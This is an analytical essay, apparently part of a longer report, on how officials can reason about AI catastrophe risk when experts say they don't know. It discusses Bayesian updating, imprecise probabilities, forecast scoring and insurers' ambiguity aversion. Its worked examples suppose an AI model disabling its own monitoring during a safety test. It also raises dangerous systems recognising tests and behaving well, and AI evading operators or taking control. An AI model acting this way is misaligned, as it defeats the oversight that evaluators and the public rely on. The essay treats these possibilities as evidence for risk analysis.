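Suppose the event is a warning sign in which a new AI model tries to switch off its own monitoring during a standard safety test. Two officials both expect this in 10% of models. The first has hardly any evidence, so her belief is Beta(0.5, 4.5). The second has studied many similar models, so his is Beta(10, 90). If one of the next five models shows the sign, her probability rises to 1.5/10, or 15%, while his rises to 11/105, or about 10.5%.

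Resilience is an advantage only if the old evidence still applies. If newer models show the sign 40% of the time, and 20 of the next 50 do so, her probability will be 37% and his only 20%. His is lower because it is still based partly on the hundred cases he remembers, which came from models unlike those now on sale.

### Turning a range into observations

An expert who gives a range has already said something about resilience, and a method from medicine extracts it. Spiegelhalter, Franklin and Bull (1989), in *Assessment, criticism and improvement of imprecise subjective probabilities*, describe a system for diagnosing heart disease in newborn babies. Three cardiologists gave ranges for how often each of 27 diseases produces particular symptoms. They thought, for example, that 30% to 40% of babies with one condition, hypoplastic left heart, would grunt. The researchers converted each range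 into an equivalent number of cases:

observations = midpoint × (1 − midpoint) / (half the width of the range)²

An estimate of 30% to 40% is equivalent to 0.35 × 0.65 / 0.05², or 91, hypothetical cases, of which about 32 involved grunting. When 7 of 19 real babies with the condition grunted, the combined fraction became 39 out of 110, which is still 35%.

Here is what the formula gives for three ranges from earlier sections, if experts had offered them for the warning sign:

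| Range | Equivalent observations | Starting probability | After 1 sign in 5 tests | After none in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 99% | 1 | 50% | 25% | 9% |
| 2% to 40% | 5 | 21% | 20% | 10% |
| 10% to 20% | 51 | 15% | 15% | 14% |

The formula treats the range as one standard error either side of the midpoint, which gives about a two-thirds chance that the true frequency lies inside it. Spiegelhalter and colleagues call this choice somewhat arbitrary. If an expert is 95% sure of her limits, the same range covers about two standard errors each way and is worth four times as many observations. The approximation is also poor for very wide ranges. For a range of 1% to 99%, the corresponding beta distribution puts about 88% of its weight inside the limits, rather than two thirds.

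A bigger problem is that the formula assumes that a narrow range reflects knowledge. Hinton called his "10% to 20%" a wild guess, yet it counts as 51 observations, while the wide interval he was confident in counts as one. An official should therefore ask how confident the expert is in the range before using the formula. Hinton's wide interval is the better guide to how readily he should change his mind.

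The cardiologists were least reliable when they were most certain. Of the 3,210 outcomes to which they gave a probability of zero, 74 occurred, so the researchers concluded that they should treat every "0%" as "0 to 4%". That correction is based on babies' symptoms and can't be carried over to AI, but the reason for making it also applies there. If an expert gives every possible answer a probability of either 0 or 100%, the formula gives the estimate the weight of infinitely many observations, so no real case can ever change it.

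### From a warning sign to a catastrophe

Hinton's actual ranges were for AI taking control. Extinction or a permanent takeover can happen only once, so there is no series of real trials to add to the imaginary ones. The official can therefore use the beta method to estimate how often to expect the sign, but she needs another step to relate the sign to the probability of catastrophe.

That step requires two more judgements: how often models would show the sign if a catastrophe were on its way, and how often they would show it anyway. Suppose she says 40% and 10%. Each sign then multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 4, and each quiet test multiplies them by 60/90, or two thirds. After five tests:

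| Signs in 5 tests | Odds multiplied by | Someone at 10% | The researcher's 2% to 40% | Measure B, on his range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 1.4% | 0.3% to 8% | Reject |
| One | 0.79 | 8% | 1.6% to 35% | Open |
| Two | 4.7 | 35% | 9% to 76% | Open |
| Three | 28 | 76% | 37% to 95% | Buy |

Seeing the sign in one of five tests slightly lowers the probability of catastrophe, because a 20% rate is closer to what she expects from a safe world than from a dangerous one. This is true even though the same result raised both officials' estimates of how common the sign is. Someone who reacted to each alarm in the news and ignored the tests without the sign would raise their probability of catastrophe when they should lower it.

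The table also assumes that the tests are independent. Testing five models that one company trained in much the same way may provide little more evidence than testing one. And if the most dangerous systems would recognise the test and behave well, the 40% might be no higher than the 10%, in which case no number of tests should change anyone's estimate. A person who believes this has an estimate of 10% that is resilient to test results, but not because of how much she knows. Other news, such as a proof that a method of control works, could still change her estimate a great deal.

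### Ranges that never narrow

The researcher's range responds to evidence because both its ends are some distance from 0 and 100%. A range of 0 to 100% may not respond at all, a problem philosophers call *belief inertia*. Joyce's example is a coin of unknown bias. If the imaginary committee includes every possible opinion about the bias, one member might start with Beta(1,000,000, 1) and another with Beta(1, 1,000,000). After a thousand tosses with 500 heads, the first still expects heads almost every time and the second almost never. However many tosses there are, some members started with opinions too strong for those tosses to change much, so the range for the probability of heads on the next toss stays at 0 to 100%.

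Joyce accepts this result for the coin. Vallinder argues that it extends beyond coins, because anyone who includes every opinion compatible with the evidence must start out with such a committee about nearly everything and will then learn nearly nothing. Leaving out the stubborn members solves the problem, but the evidence doesn't determine which ones to leave out, so the choice is partly subjective. Vallinder thinks ranges therefore lose much of their advantage, since the main reason for preferring them was to avoid subjective choices. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the same dilemma. Bradley maintains that some sets of probabilities still do better than single ones on consistency, learning and indifference to how someone describes the problem.

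Leaving out the stubborn members is clearly right for an official, and the statistician Peter Walley showed one way to do it. *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) recounts his proof that complete ignorance stays complete whatever the data. He proposed *near-ignorance* instead. In his best-known model, committee members may start by expecting any frequency between 0 and 100%, but all give that expectation the weight of the same limited number of imaginary observations, often two. After one sign in five tests, their estimates have narrowed to between 1/7 (14%) and 3/7 (43%).

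This remedy can fail when people can observe only an imperfect indicator of what they want to learn, such as a system's behaviour in a test when they want to know its real aims. A member who is nearly certain that the system is safe can dismiss every alarm as a test error. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) proves that learning can then become impossible again, mainly because of members who are almost completely certain. Removing them restores learning, but the cut-off for removal is arbitrary.

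Two conditions are therefore enough to avoid inertia about a catastrophe: a lower limit clearly above 0% and an upper limit clearly below 100%, and some agreement on how strong each piece of evidence is. Hinton's interval meets the first. If three independent alarms each multiplied the odds by 4, his lower limit would rise from 1% to 39%, whereas a lower limit of zero would stay at zero. The exact starting limit matters less as evidence builds up, since a limit of 0.5% would also reach about 39% with one more piece of evidence that doubled the odds.

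### Evidence that widens a range

Evidence can also widen a range no matter what the evidence turns out to be. This is *dilation*, which earlier gave someone who follows maximin a reason to pay a friend to keep quiet. The philosopher Roger White used a similar case to object to ranges. As in the friend's case, you know nothing about a certain claim, but someone else knows whether it is true. He writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He paints over the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads, then tosses it, and it lands with the claim facing up.

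The coin has landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so a committee member who gave the claim a probability of x now gives heads:

0.5x / (0.5x + 0.5(1 − x)) = x

Your probability for heads therefore widens from 50% to the whole range from 0 to 100%, whichever side lands face up. White thinks this is absurd. You knew before the toss that you would end up with the wide range, and seeing a painted coin land seems to give you no evidence about whether a fair toss came up heads. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) adds that in this example either the original 50% seems too precise or the later range seems too imprecise.

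Joyce replies that the painted side does tell you something. It ties the result of the toss to a claim you know nothing about, so your ignorance about the claim becomes ignorance about how the coin landed. The 50% was right for a toss with no such tie. This seems a good answer to the charge of irrationality, but it doesn't remove the practical disadvantage. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, examine whether people could avoid that disadvantage by updating their sets differently or by ruling out sets that dilate.

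An official could encounter dilation in a more ordinary case. Suppose she puts the probability of catastrophe at exactly 10% and commissions a report from an evaluator whose quality she doesn't know. She thinks the evaluator reaches the right verdict between 30% and 95% of the time. If the verdict is "safe", her range becomes 0.6% to 21%. If it is "dangerous", her range becomes 5% to 68%. At 10%, she would have bought measure A and rejected measure B, but either verdict leaves her unsure about at least one of them.

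She can reduce the problem before she pays for the report. If she establishes that the evaluator does no worse than a coin toss, a verdict of "safe" puts her estimate between 0.6% and 10%, and "dangerous" puts it between 10% and 68%. These ranges are still wide, but each verdict can now move her estimate in only one direction. It makes sense to test the evaluator on systems with publicly known faults before asking it about new ones.

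### Why ranges are hard to score

An exact forecast can be scored with a *strictly proper* rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score only when they report the probability they believe. One such rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes the probability is 10% expects a score of 0.09 if she reports 10%, 0.0925 if she reports 5%, and 0.1 if she reports 20%.

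Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* that a score that never lets forecasters do better by misreporting their range must give every forecast the same score. Part of the reasoning is that a forecaster whose honest range is 0 to 100% must do at least as well by reporting it as by reporting anything else, at every probability, including when the event is certain or impossible. So "0 to 100%" must score at least as well as "10%" whether or not the event happens. But a forecaster who believes exactly 10% must not gain by switching to "0 to 100%", so the two reports must always score the same, which makes the score useless. Singh and colleagues also review earlier results showing that attempts to get around this can reward false precision.

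Counting how many of the forecast events occur doesn't help much either, because an expert can get a perfect record by giving ranges too wide to be informative. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) calls a set of ranges *imprecisely calibrated* if the number of events that occur lies between the sum of the lower limits and the sum of the upper limits. Ten forecasts of "2% to 40%" pass if between one and four of the events occur. Ten forecasts of "1% to 99%" fail only if all the events occur or none do, and forecasts of "0% to 100%" always pass.

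Officials have three ways to keep some discipline:

- **Limit the width.** Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, let a forecaster give a narrow interval and judge her by whichever end is closer to the outcome. Without a limit on width, she could say 0 to 100% each time and never be wrong.
- **Score the midpoint.** Spiegelhalter's team did this with the Brier score. Of 297 symptoms with midpoints between 41% and 50%, 44% occurred. The method tests the doctors' best guesses but ignores the width of their ranges.
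- **Pay by results, with a random rule.** Singh and colleagues have the decision-maker pay the forecaster a share of what the decision earns, and choose at random, after the forecast, how to weigh the probabilities in the range. If the official always used maximin, an expert could misstate the lower limit without losing anything. When any weighting might come up, the whole range matters and honesty is the best policy.

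The payment scheme needs a decision with many options, such as how much to spend, because most misreports would not change a choice between buying and rejecting a measure. The forecaster must also be alive to collect the payment, so all three methods are only for events less severe than extinction.

### Tracking smaller harms

Harford notes that the usual way to discipline forecasters, "set a deadline and wait", is not much use for predictions that everyone will die. He sees more promise in forecasts of smaller losses, which people can observe and which may reveal something about larger ones. His example is the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in September 2026.

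The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a system that collects forecasts every week from four leading AI models from different model families. Each model searches the web, reads sources, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and a list of its main sources. The published forecast is the median of the four. The questions cover epidemics, cyberattacks and AI systems acting against people's intentions, at several levels of harm. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that an event can reach each level through deaths, illness or economic damage, so $220 billion of losses counts the same as 100,000 deaths.

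For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, the launch figures were:

| Deadline | AIRO | Human experts, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | Not given |
| End of 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| End of 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| End of 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

Harford's figure for 2050 was under 5%, perhaps because he saw a different week's run. The individual models' estimates for that date ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. If the loss were the 1,000 units assumed throughout, each of these figures would justify Measure A but not Measure B for a government planning to 2050.

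The project also measures resilience in advance. It asks the models to suppose that AI capabilities in six months are at the 75th percentile of what they expect. The forecast for 2030 then rises by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. An official can ask a human expert the same kind of question. An expert who won't give a probability may still be able to say that faster progress would raise it by half.

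The forecasts themselves warrant caution. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that a model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark in July 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of tournaments up to May, found that professional forecasters were still well ahead of individual AI systems. Even matching superforecasters may not be enough on this subject. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress the most and AI experts less so. That finding concerns the speed of progress, not its danger, but it is a reason to give somewhat less weight to the superforecasters' very low estimates from 2022.

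The value of the smaller harms as evidence depends on their cause. A rise in damage from AI systems that evade their operators would be evidence for the kind of catastrophe Hinton fears. A rise in fraud by people using AI would be much weaker evidence, even if it cost more. Hubinger could also point out that his concern is superintelligence, which might cause no small disasters before the large one. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) offer a way to choose better indicators. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find questions whose answers would change the interviewees' estimates of AI risk, and collected 75 questions.

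### What to write down

An agnostic judgement is easy to revise dishonestly, because "I don't know" is compatible with almost anything that happens later. A written record prevents this if it fixes the likely responses to evidence before the evidence arrives. For the invented researcher, it could look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | How likely is it that by the end of 2050 AI will have killed nearly everyone or permanently taken control, with present safety work and neither measure? |
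| First answer | "I don't know. Nobody does." |
| Kind of agnosticism | Has studied the question; gives limits but no best guess |
| Range | 2% to 40%, very confident |
| Basis | Separate ranges for three steps; no record of frequencies |
| Assumption | No world war halts AI research |
| What would change it | Five tests: no signs gives 0.3% to 8%, three give 37% to 95% |
| Forecast to score | 11% to 22% chance that the next model shows the sign |
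| Decision and rule | Buy A; wait for the tests before deciding on B, under minimax regret |
| Next review | After five tests or one year, whichever comes first |

The other estimates in the record determine the forecast to score. Suppose the sign appears in 40% of tests when a catastrophe is coming and 10% otherwise. A 2% risk of catastrophe then implies an 11% chance of seeing the sign in the next test, and a 40% risk implies 22%. If the sign later appears in half of all tests, at least one of the recorded estimates is wrong, most likely the guess about how often harmless models show the sign.

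The official should also keep the interview questions in their original wording and order, and the names of the main sources, as AIRO's models do. When the estimate changes, she should add a dated entry explaining why and leave the old entry unchanged. Later readers can then see whether the researcher moved from 40% to 8% because five tests turned up nothing or because the minister wanted a lower number.

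## Whether agnosticism is treated differently from a moderate probability in practice

A written record can keep "I don't know" separate from "10%", but the people who act on it may not. A researcher who declines to give a probability might still behave as if he had one in mind. A minister who hears him might respond as she would to "10%", or might ignore him. Experiments and surveys can show how people behave, but not whether they should behave that way. Most of the evidence comes from gambling, insurance and sports forecasts, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

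### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, each with 100 balls. The first holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The second holds only red and black balls, in an unknown ratio. People name a colour and win $100 if they draw it. Most don't mind which colour they name, but would rather draw from the first urn.

Someone who treated the second urn as a 50% chance would have no reason to prefer the first. No other probability explains her preference either. If she avoids betting on red from the second urn because she thinks red is less than 50% likely, she should be glad to bet on black from it, but she avoids that too. Economists call this preference for known odds *ambiguity aversion*.

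Later experimenters measured the strength of this aversion by varying the number of winning balls in the first urn. If someone finds the unknown urn as attractive as a known one with 42 winning balls out of 100, she is treating an unknown chance like a known 42%. She would therefore give up 8 percentage points from a known 50% chance to avoid the unknown urn.

The preference can also reverse. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, point out that it depends on how likely the outcome is and whether it is a gain or a loss. The usual pattern is:

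| | Unlikely outcome | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | People often prefer unknown odds | People prefer known odds |
| Loss | People prefer known odds | People often prefer unknown odds |

One explanation is that people pull an unknown probability towards the middle. They treat a chance of roughly 10% as if it were higher, which makes an unlikely prize more attractive and an unlikely loss more frightening. They treat a chance of roughly 90% as if it were lower, which has the opposite effects. This can't be the full explanation, because the chance of winning in Ellsberg's game is already in the middle.

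Most experts who give a number for AI catastrophe describe an unlikely loss, so we should expect people to dislike not knowing the odds. When people buy insurance against small risks, not knowing the probability can raise what they will pay by as much as the fair price of the cover. An official who reacted that strongly to a 10% risk of catastrophe would act as if it were 20%, the point at which Measure B breaks even. Someone who already thought catastrophe likely might instead take some comfort in hearing that nobody knows the odds.

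### What insurers charge for not knowing

Insurance professionals price uncertain risks for a living, so they are a better guide to policy decisions than people betting on draws from urns. Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, asked actuaries to advise a computer manufacturer on what to charge for a warranty. The actuaries suggested considerably higher prices when the probability of a loss was ambiguous than when it was well specified.

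A cautious insurer can have a good reason to treat an uncertain probability differently from a known one. Suppose it covers 1,000 computers, each with a 1% chance of failing independently of the others. It can expect about ten claims. If the chance is instead equally likely to be 0.5% for every computer or 1.5% for every computer, it should expect either about five claims or about fifteen, so its costs are less predictable although the average is the same. But this reason disappears if a shared defect would make all the computers fail together. The insurer then pays for either all 1,000 computers or none, and its chance of paying is 1% whether the probability is known or uncertain.

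The prices that Hogarth and Kunreuther collected don't fit this reasoning. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice with known probabilities, failed to predict the prices when losses were perfectly correlated. Human extinction would be a perfectly correlated loss, since it would happen to everyone at once.

Cabantous and colleagues compared two ways of not knowing. They asked 80 people in the American insurance industry, about two thirds of them actuaries, what they would charge to insure a house against $100,000 of damage from fire, flood or a hurricane. Each person priced three situations, with estimates of the yearly risk from two modelling firms. These are the results for one-year contracts, leaving out administrative costs:

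| What the two firms said | Average premium (geometric mean) | Median premium | Expected loss at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both said 1% | $1,281 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Both said 0.5% to 2% | $1,596 | $1,500 | $1,250 |
| One said 0.5%, the other 2% | $1,668 | $1,925 | $1,250 |

On average, the insurers charged 25% more for the agreed range than for the agreed 1%, and 30% more when the firms disagreed. Cabantous and colleagues conclude that insurers are averse to both kinds of ambiguity. But the midpoint of the range is 1.25%, which makes the expected loss 25% higher, so an insurer who used the midpoint and kept the same percentage margin would also have charged 25% more.

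The researchers checked for this by subtracting the expected loss from each premium, but they subtracted $1,125 in the two ambiguous cases, when 1.25% of $100,000 is $1,250. With the correct figure, the mean margin is still higher for the range than for the agreed 1% ($857 compared with $632), and so is the median ($250 compared with zero). These margins are some evidence of ambiguity aversion, but weaker evidence than the headline figures.

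These professionals treated an agreed range roughly as they would a moderate probability near its midpoint. For a range as narrow as 0.5% to 2%, the midpoint (1.25%) and the geometric mean (1%) hardly differ. The choice matters more for the invented researcher's range of 2% to 40%, where the midpoint is 21% and the geometric mean is 9%. An official with the insurers' habits would therefore buy Measure B, and she might not notice that she had chosen a specific probability.

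Disagreement between the firms had no consistent effect beyond that of the range. It lowered the average premium by 8.3% for fire and raised it by 8.5% for floods and 13.9% for hurricanes, but only the fire difference was statistically significant.

The type of hazard also affected what the insurers thought of the firms. For fire, all the insurers considered the firms competent when both said 1%, compared with 79% when both gave the range and 60% when they disagreed. For hurricanes, the figures were 66%, 80% and 69%. About half the insurers found it unusual for two firms to agree on exactly 1% for a hurricane, while about a third found it unusual for both to give the range. The groups were small, and the hurricane differences could easily be due to chance. They still make sense, because insurers have long claims records for house fires but depend on climate models for hurricanes. AI catastrophe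 has even less of a record than hurricanes, so an expert who gives a range may seem more competent than one who gives an exact figure.

These prices were hypothetical, and they came from volunteers who heard about the survey through trade associations. In practice, insurers can also limit or refuse cover when they don't know the odds, but a government can't opt out of exposure to AI catastrophe.

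### What vague categories lose

In 1961 America's Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion would overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%. In writing, they told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were favourable. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) retell this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* and measure how much information such vague wording loses.

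In one study, researchers took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made on 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. They rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a broad category and recalculated the Brier scores, on which lower is better. They did this with two categories, to match phrases like "we judge that"; with three, to match low, moderate and high confidence; and with seven, to match a scale of probability words that American intelligence agencies have used.

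| Number of equal categories | Average worsening, all forecasters | Average worsening, superforecasters | What a 2% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 31% | 562% | 25% |
| Three | 12% | 236% | 17% |
| Seven | 2% | 40% | 7% |

Rounding into two categories worsened the superforecasters' scores by 142% on the median question. The loss is so large partly because their original errors were tiny. If a forecaster says 2% and the event doesn't happen, her Brier score is 0.0004. Rounding her forecast to 25% raises it to 0.0625, which is over 150 times as large.

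Rounding can also reverse a decision. With two categories, every forecast below 50% becomes 25%, so an official would buy Measure B even if the forecaster thought the risk was 2%. With seven categories, she would reject B, but she would buy Measure A even if the forecaster thought the risk was 0.5%.

The study is good evidence that numbers can be useful even when a subject is complicated, but it is weaker evidence about AI catastrophe. The average forecast came only 76 days before its question closed, and every question had an answer that someone could check. The results were also mixed for forecasts below about 14%, where many estimates of AI catastrophe lie. Superforecasters gained more from precision there than in the middle of the scale, and rounding those forecasts into the lowest of the seven categories made their median score 32% worse. For forecasters as a whole, the same rounding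 made the average score 3.4% worse but the median score slightly better. Nobody has shown that Hinton forecasts as well as a superforecaster, so an official can't infer that his 10% is more informative than "somewhere below 14%".

### Whether listeners trust an adviser who admits uncertainty

Experts may avoid admitting uncertainty for fear of losing their audience. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event, then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure" than of confident ones, but they didn't mark advisers down for giving a range or a probability, or for calling one outcome more likely than another. Given a choice, they were more likely to pick an adviser whose advice was uncertain than one whose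 advice was certain. However, people disliked it when confident-seeming advisers added "probably", according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*.

Listeners seem to object more to an adviser who lacks confidence in herself than to an uncertain forecast. The hypothetical researcher might do better to say "I'm confident that the risk is between 2% and 40%" than "I don't know, maybe 2% to 40%".

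The same two psychologists later studied whether people follow uncertain advice (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023, *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*). Across 12 studies, 17,615 participants predicted outcomes such as the number of points in a football game, then saw an adviser's best guess. In most of the studies, they chose whether their own prediction or the adviser's would determine a cash bonus. Some participants saw only the best guess, such as 45 points, while others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In all but one study, people followed the advice more often when it came with an interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

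Participants in those studies all received a best guess, which the invented researcher refuses to give. An experiment in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) suggests that leaving out the best guess matters. Participants read that British unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" had no clear effect on their trust in the figure, but giving the range without the 116,000 lowered trust.

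Van der Bles and colleagues combined four experiments with 4,249 participants and found that stating uncertainty in words reduced trust more than giving a numerical range. A statement that the figure was uncertain and could be higher or lower reduced trust in it by 0.55 standard deviations, while a range around a best estimate reduced it by 0.15. Trust in the people responsible for the figure fell by 0.21 with the statement and hardly at all with the range. In a test on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a rate of 3.9% had no measurable effect on their trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

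On *Newsnight*, Hinton gave a number and then said that nobody knew how to estimate it, which resembles the statement that reduced trust the most. Saying "about 10%, and somewhere between 2% and 40%" would probably have reduced trust less. But listeners might not notice how wide that range is. In one of the experiments, doubling or halving the range hardly changed how uncertain people thought the figure was. An official who hears "2% to 40%" may therefore need someone to tell her that the range is wide enough to leave B undecided.

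Those experiments concerned present facts, and the results may differ for forecasts. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites a study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less general trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. Gaertig and Simmons also asked about COVID-19 deaths in one of their studies, but they measured whether people followed the advice, and someone might be more willing to follow advice that gives a range while trusting scientists less for giving it.

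### The reaction to "more than 10%"

In September 2026, a great many people heard an AI researcher, Evan Hubinger, give a probability. Axios reports that Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which contained no probability, had over 110 million views, and that the warning became "vastly more explosive" when Hubinger backed it. The number may not have been the reason, because Hubinger was also a senior person at the same company, and his confirmation that he and his colleagues believed AI could kill everyone could have alarmed people without a percentage.

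Many people saw Hubinger's post as a public relations blunder or as marketing before Anthropic's share sale. In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for other senators. Axios concludes that people outside the laboratories increasingly heard such estimates as a safety alarm. This is a journalist's impression rather than a poll result, but it suggests that many listeners took the 10% more literally than Hubinger's colleagues would have.

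The number also drew criticism. Shendruk singles out Hubinger's 10%, objecting that it makes him sound as if he knows something the rest of us don't. Her table of well-known estimates lists Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, at ">0%", in the same column as another expert's ">80%". There, ">0%" looks like a very low estimate, though it excludes only zero. Ball objects more broadly, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, that the AI industry itself has imposed the story of extinction. That objection would apply equally to a warning without a number.

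Some of the people who responded to the alarm gave no probability. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, Green (2026) announced that 42 mathematicians had written to the society's president. Responding to people who suspect the companies of hype, Green argues that mathematicians can see for themselves how fast AI is developing and should be very worried about it. A mathematician with no stake in an AI company can answer that suspicion whether or not she has a p(doom).

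It is hard to compare this with the reaction to a plain statement of ignorance. Over a year earlier, Hassabis refused to give a number in a long podcast, so any difference in attention could be due to the timing or the setting. Hinton's *Newsnight* answer is a slightly better comparison because it contained both a number and an admission that nobody knows. One newspaper's summary kept the number but raised it to "over 10%". That is only one example, but it shows how an agnostic answer can reach the public as a moderate probability.

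### What agnostics do

Timothy Gowers has described how he decided what to do about AI risk while agnostic about it. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was moving into AI safety immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, and founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute in September 2026. Gowers joined its scientific advisory panel, though he was not an expert and did not share Tsimerman's level of concern. He had worried mainly about climate change, but he knew that many intelligent people disagreed with him about AI and had thought about it much more than he had.

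Joining a panel takes so little effort that it would make sense at almost any probability, so it doesn't show that Gowers was acting on a moderate one. But he also writes that part of him had resisted thinking about the subject because of what he might then have to do. He wonders whether, if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he could look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk. By his own account, then, he felt less obliged to act while he didn't know than he would have at a fairly high probability.

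He also decided to think harder about the risk when he joined the panel, and he later read a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. A person with a firm 10% would have had less reason to do this than someone whose estimate could still change a lot. But he had avoided such books for some time, which he compares to never reading Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* because people had told him it would make him a vegetarian. An official who interviews an agnostic should bear in mind that the expert may have avoided the evidence because he feared what he would have to do if it persuaded him.

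Other agnostics have recommended different policies. Cowen concluded from "radical agnosticism" that society should go ahead with AI, while Hassabis wants about ten times as much work on the risks. Their recommendations seem to depend more on what they think AI will bring, and on whether anyone could slow it down, than on their shared refusal to predict.

A survey could show whether researchers who decline to give a probability generally support the same policies as those who say, for example, 10%. Field's survey comes closest among those discussed here, but Field did not ask for probabilities. Field asked when people should build AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science and engineering, with options from "never" to "as fast as possible". Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon". Respondents who wanted to build such systems soon were more likely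 to agree that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, averaging 3.4 on a five-point scale of agreement, compared with 1.8 for those who never wanted to build them.

Neither this evidence nor the other surveys of AI experts described earlier compare agnostics with people who give moderate estimates. A better survey would let researchers decline to give a probability, ask them why, and then ask everyone whether they would pay for Measures A and B. If those who declined chose A and rejected B as often as those who said 10%, they would be acting as if they held a moderate probability.

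### Whether they should behave differently

A firm estimate of 10% and an agnostic's range of 2% to 40% both justify Measure A. They differ on Measure B, which is justified only above 20%. Only the agnostic has a reason to pay for research that might put the right figure above that threshold, so Gowers was right to start reading.

An official has less reason than an insurer to add a margin for ambiguity, since she faces one catastrophe rather than thousands of separate claims. If she adds one anyway because she dislikes unknown odds, she should also add it to the risks of the measure. Suppose she counts a 10% risk of catastrophe as 20%, which makes B's benefit just equal to its cost. If B also has roughly a 0.5% chance of causing a separate loss of 1,000 units, and nobody knows those odds either, she should count that chance as 1%. This adds 10 units to B's cost, so she should reject it.

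Listeners can reasonably trust a number less after learning how uncertain it is, and van der Bles and colleagues say much the same about their participants. But an official who trusts Hubinger's number less should move back towards the estimate she would have had without it, rather than conclude that AI is safe. If that estimate was 5%, Measure A is worth buying even if she ignores him completely.
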